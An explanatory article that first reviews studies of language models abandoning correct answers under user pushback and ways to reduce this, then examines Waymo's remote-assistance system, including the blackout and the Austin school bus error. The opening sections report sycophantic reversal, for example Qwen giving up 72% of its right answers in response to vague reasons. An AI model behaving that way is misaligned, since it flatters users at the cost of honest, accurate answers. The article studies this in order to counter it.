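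Bui found that models did not have to reject valid hints to resist mistaken ones. The study tested four models on 476 difficult academic questions, with hints that were valid half the time. Stronger instructions to stand firm made the models reject more hints of both kinds. Recording claims first raised balanced accuracy by 5.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of mistaken hints resisted and the share of valid hints accepted.

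The method helps less when the agent rarely gives way or has not checked its work. Gemini 4.0 Argon, the most accurate of the five models, spoiled none of its 15 good drafts without the list of claims and one with it. In a financial task, smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, and their accuracy fell when they kept it despite a helpful hint. Listing claims too early in a coding session could also lead the agent to keep unfinished work. Writing the list only when the agent's overall confidence was below 90% avoided much of this and used 85% fewer tokens on the lists. Under this rule, Gemini 3.8 Flash fixed 74% of validly reported bugs, compared with 52% without a list.

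The interactive tests used simulated users, whose mistaken complaints were usually short objections with no failing case. A real user may mix a valid point with a mistaken one, or give a detailed but wrong reason, and such complaints would be harder to handle.

### What a designer can do

Models give more weight to a source when they are told it is more accurate, so it helps to include a note that a reviewer has been right on 90% of similar cases. In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the "professor" was only a phrase in the user's message, so any user can gain an expert's influence by mentioning one. The builder's software should therefore supply the accuracy figure from past records. Models may still change their answers more than that figure justifies, so a builder with a fixed set of answers can calculate the combined probability outside the model.

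When someone disputes a model's answer, the model should ask for a reason that someone can check. Asking "Which test failed?", for example, separates a real bug from a vague complaint. The model should not give weight to a statement that only sounds like a reason. Qwen gave up 72% of its right answers in response to statements such as "the relevant principle points to" a wrong option, with no principle named, compared with 38% when the pushback gave no reason. Instructions against sycophancy barely reduced the 72% figure.

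**An agent can check a claim with a tool** by running the failing case or looking up the disputed fact. The result has to bear directly on the question. Tran gave four models one retrieved sentence for each question they had persistently got wrong. Sentences containing the answer corrected 67% to 76% of the errors, while other sentences corrected at most 12%. Irrelevant sentences also made models abandon up to 70% of their right answers, so a tool should return nothing rather than a loosely related passage. If the user is stating a requirement instead of a fact, the agent can't use a check to overrule them, though it may still ask whether it has understood.

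Tests should measure both how often a model abandons right answers and how often it keeps wrong ones. The test set should therefore contain right and wrong answers, each challenged with a bare objection, a right alternative and a wrong alternative where these apply. The builder should let the model reply in full and count changes to "uncertain" separately.

The two error rates then have to be weighted by how often real users are right. In Bui's review of reports, recording claims first cut false reversals from 55% to 12% but raised missed corrections from 4% to 8%. If both errors are equally harmful, recording claims first reduces the total harm as long as fewer than about 91% of complaints are valid. That figure is rough because the rise in missed corrections is a single case out of 25. The share of valid complaints could easily be higher than that for a tool whose users are experts correcting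 their own documents, and it could be well below that for a public chatbot.

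## Staffing the human side: Waymo's remote assistance

A company that relies on human answers has to train people, get each question to someone who can answer promptly, and plan for busy periods and wrong replies. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, does this on a large scale, and some of the details are public because regulators and lawmakers asked about them.

### What a car can ask and an agent can answer

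A Waymo car drives itself, and nobody watches it continuously. When it meets an ambiguous situation, it can send a query to *remote assistance*, a pool of agents in operations centres. Waymo's *Fleet response* explains that an agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. The agent can then supply:

- *An answer to a question*, such as which lane a strange arrangement of cones is meant to close.
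- *A lane closure*, which the car takes into account when planning its route.
- *A lane* that the car should use.
- *A proposed path*. In one illustration, an agent guides a car on a blocked, narrow street to make room for a truck by using a private driveway, which the car would normally avoid.

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave more detail in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026). Software matches each request with an available agent certified for that type. Agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time they take to look at the scene. The car keeps making its own decisions in the meantime, and it resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. Some requests are only an extra check, made when the car is already confident enough to proceed.

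According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the driving system can "use or reject" what the agent sends. In one of McNamara's examples, a car waited to take a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Waymo's remote agents cannot drive the cars. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 they had used it only in training. Without remote driving, agents are limited in what they can do in an emergency. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* describes a car that blocked an ambulance after a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in early 2026. A police officer contacted Waymo through a QR code on the car, got in and drove it away. The episode lasted just under three minutes, and the ambulance found another route.

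### Whether answering is part of driving

Waymo says that its agents give advice and the car does all the driving. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, disagrees. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, even if the car controls the steering and brakes. Waymo describes the agent's answer as just one additional input. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal in a modern car is also just one input to a computer, yet the person pressing it is a driver.

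The label matters legally because it affects who needs a driving licence and who is accountable for a mistake. The industry's standard definition of remote assistance, which covers information or advice from a remote person to a driverless vehicle, supports Waymo's description. But if a car waits for an answer before moving, its safety still depends partly on the agent's accuracy. Koopman similarly says the real question is whether the car and the agent together are safe enough.

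### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. About half were in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines. The 70 included a senior US team that dealt with collisions and the police, so fewer than 70 were free for ordinary questions.

Waymo does not disclose how many requests its agents receive. If, for illustration, each request took an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 140 requests a minute, enough for each of the 3,000 cars to get an answer about once every 21 minutes. The fleet drives about four million miles a week, so this would be about one answer for every 2.8 miles.

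Those figures assume that every agent is always busy, which would leave cars waiting. The standard formula for staffing call centres gives the average wait for a free agent in this example, assuming that requests arrive independently of each other:

| Share of time agents are busy | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 second |
| 95% | 5 seconds |
| 98% | 17 seconds |
| More requests than agents can handle | Keeps growing until requests fall |

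A large pool can therefore be busy most of the time and still answer quickly, but it has little spare capacity for a surge. If each car asked for help once every 15 minutes, 200 requests would arrive each minute and the queue would grow by 60. After ten minutes, 600 cars would be waiting, and the next car to ask would wait more than four minutes.

A growing fleet also needs more agents or fewer questions per car. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had 4,488 cars by November 2026. With the same 70 agents and 30 seconds per request, each car could get an answer only once every 32 minutes. McNamara writes that better software has substantially reduced the number of requests per mile, but gives no figures.

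Waymo does publish the time a signal takes to travel one way between a car and an agent. The median is about 150 milliseconds for US centres and 250 for those abroad. A car travelling at 35 mph covers about 2.3 metres in 150 milliseconds and 3.9 metres in 250. This delay matters much less than it would if agents were steering, because a person needs several seconds to understand the scene and the car is still avoiding collisions by itself. A builder should instead measure the full time from request to answer, including the slowest cases, because a good median can hide long waits during a surge in requests.

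### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) described what happened in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply.

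This caused no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for replies, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and resumed most of it the next day.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stop that needs outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and staff or emergency workers had to move it after the rest. Waymo points out that the total also includes stops for other reasons, such as heavy traffic, so it does not show how many cars were waiting for an agent.

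In the filing, Waymo reports two cases in which emergency workers moved a car themselves, and says it can't speak for emergency workers' wider experience. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* is more critical, describing hundreds of cars that stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles.

The staffing calculation fails in a blackout because requests no longer arrive independently. One power cut makes hundreds of cars request help for the same reason, and each car may have to request it again at the next intersection. If all 829 cars had requested help at once, 70 agents taking 30 seconds per request would have needed about six minutes to answer them all. A staff large enough to answer them promptly would have almost nothing to do on a normal day.

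Waymo's changes therefore reduce the number of questions and speed up its response. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context so that they ask less often. Asking less often makes sense when the queue is long, because the longer wait lowers the asking threshold, the confidence a car needs to act alone. Marking a whole region once also saves agents from answering hundreds of questions about single intersections.

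Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, says a driverless truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars are also designed to pull over somewhere safe if they lose their connection. A slow reply during a blackout is harder to handle, because the connection still works and the car may already be in an intersection.

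### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an agent in Michigan gave a Waymo car in Austin a wrong answer. Speed was not the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, describes the case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, and three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, the remote agent answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.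 There was no crash.

The NTSB's preliminary account, released on 3 March 2026, does not explain why the agent answered "No". The cause was still under investigation at the time.

The Austin case shows a gap in the assurance that a car can reject advice. A car can check a proposed path against its sensors and refuse it if a cyclist is in the way. But the car in Austin asked about the bus's signals because it was unsure of them, so it had less basis for rejecting the answer. Once it accepted that the signals were not active, driving on would have seemed safe and legal.

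The question also covered two things at once, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions, each with a "can't tell" option, might have exposed the mistake.

### A stricter standard for "go"

The NTSB has not said whether a second check would have prevented the error. The following analysis uses assumed figures to show what difference one could make.

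Suppose the car estimates a 90% probability that the signals are active, and agents answer this type of question correctly 98% of the time. If the car treats the answer as fallible evidence, one "No" reduces the probability to about 16%. If passing an active school bus is 100 times as bad as waiting for an inactive one, the car should go only when that probability is below about 1%.

| Answers | Probability that the signals are active | Better choice |
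|---|---|---|
| One "Yes" | 99.8% | Wait |
| One "No" | 16% | Wait |
| Two "No" answers from independent agents | 0.4% | Go |
| Two "No" answers, if the second agent repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 9% | Wait |

Even a car that started at 50% should wait after one "No", because the probability would still be 2%. Under these assumptions, one "stop" answer should be enough to keep the car where it is, but a "go" answer should need confirmation.

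If the first agent in Austin simply missed the signals or pressed the wrong button, a second agent would probably have caught the mistake. If the video was unclear or out of date, both might have answered "No". The second agent should therefore see a fresh view of the scene and not the first agent's answer. The car could also wait until its own cameras show that the stop arms have folded in. That would have prevented the violation whatever the reason for the agent's error, as long as the car could recognise the arms.

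Under the stricter standard, each second check takes an agent's time and each extra wait holds up traffic. This is probably acceptable for school buses, because the stop is usually short and other drivers have to wait too. At a dark intersection, the same rule would have doubled the number of answers needed just as agents were falling behind, and a car waiting there can block an ambulance. A builder therefore needs to set the standard for each type of question and decide in advance what the car should do when no second agent is free.

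### Measuring agents' mistakes

The 98% in the example is a guess, because no robotaxi company has published how often its agents are wrong. Waymo should be able to calculate its own error rate, since McNamara writes that it logs every interaction and checks samples of agents' work for correctness and handling time. Agents must pass a test for each type of request, partly based on recordings of real events, and retrain every six months. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and needs more training before returning to live work. The testing firm TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and found that it followed the industry's guidelines.

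These measures are sensible, but an average accuracy could hide the errors that matter most. A builder should count wrong "go" answers and wrong "stop" answers separately for each type of question. Some test cases should come from rare situations, such as active school buses, because agents may see too few of them in ordinary work for a reliable figure. Agents judged on speed have a reason to rush, so the builder should also check whether the fastest answers are wrong more often.

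### What lawmakers and regulators have asked

Markey wrote to seven companies about remote assistance on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo revealed that some of its agents were in the Philippines. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports what the inquiry found:

- All seven companies refused to say how often agents help their vehicles.
- Only Waymo uses agents abroad, and those agents need a local driving licence but not a US one.
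- Typical one-way delays range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit.
- Every company said that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, which the Austin case puts in doubt.

Waymo's refusal to publish request rates is the most important of these findings for judging the arrangement. The company also declined to describe any incidents in which remote assistance played a part, calling the details confidential business information. Without this information, outsiders cannot work out how much the cars rely on people or how often the people are wrong.

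The evidence about location and delay is weaker. The report cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds made remote *driving* dangerous, but according to the report, no study has found a limit on delay for remote *assistance*. It also raises the question of whether a slow connection or the lack of a US licence contributed to the Austin error. Overseas staffing didn't cause that error, because the agent was in Michigan, but it could cause others if, for example, an agent misunderstands a local road rule. Waymo says it trains overseas agents in these rules.

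Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill setting reporting requirements and standards for agents' location, qualifications and delays. Representative Carter (2026) asked the Transportation Department to investigate the use of agents abroad. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to stop driverless vehicles from obstructing emergency services (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

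The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, is examining the school-bus problem more widely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software defect that made Waymo cars set off too early after stopping or slowing down for a school bus. Waymo finished updating the affected cars on 17 November 2025, about eight weeks before the Austin case.

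In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether that update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding of fault. The NTSB's account links an agent's answer to only one incident, the 12 January case, so better answers from agents might prevent only a small share of the incidents.

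### Directions from people on the road

Waymo's cars also have to take guidance from people the company has never trained. A police officer who waves traffic through an intersection is overriding the car's usual rules without being asked. On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall to improve how its cars respond to such directions. The recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet, and Waymo finished the software update on 6 November.

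The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. This suggests that the car treated the instruction as over once it lost sight of the officer. A human driver would normally keep waiting, and a car likewise needs to keep following an instruction until the officer changes it or good evidence shows that it no longer applies.

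The car must also decide whose directions to follow. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what happens if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer sends the car onto a road it is not allowed to use. Waymo can test its own agents and record their accuracy, but it has no record for a stranger at an intersection. A remote agent could help identify the person, but there may not be time in traffic to ask.

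A second recall, filed the same day, covers cars that entered closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports at least eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. At the end of November, it was still working on a permanent fix.

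Waymo's description of remote assistance gives an unusual arrangement of cones as an example of when a car might ask for help. But according to the recall notice, the cars were "improperly recognizing" closed lanes. A car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not detect any uncertainty and so may not ask an agent for help, in which case hiring more agents would not fix the problem.
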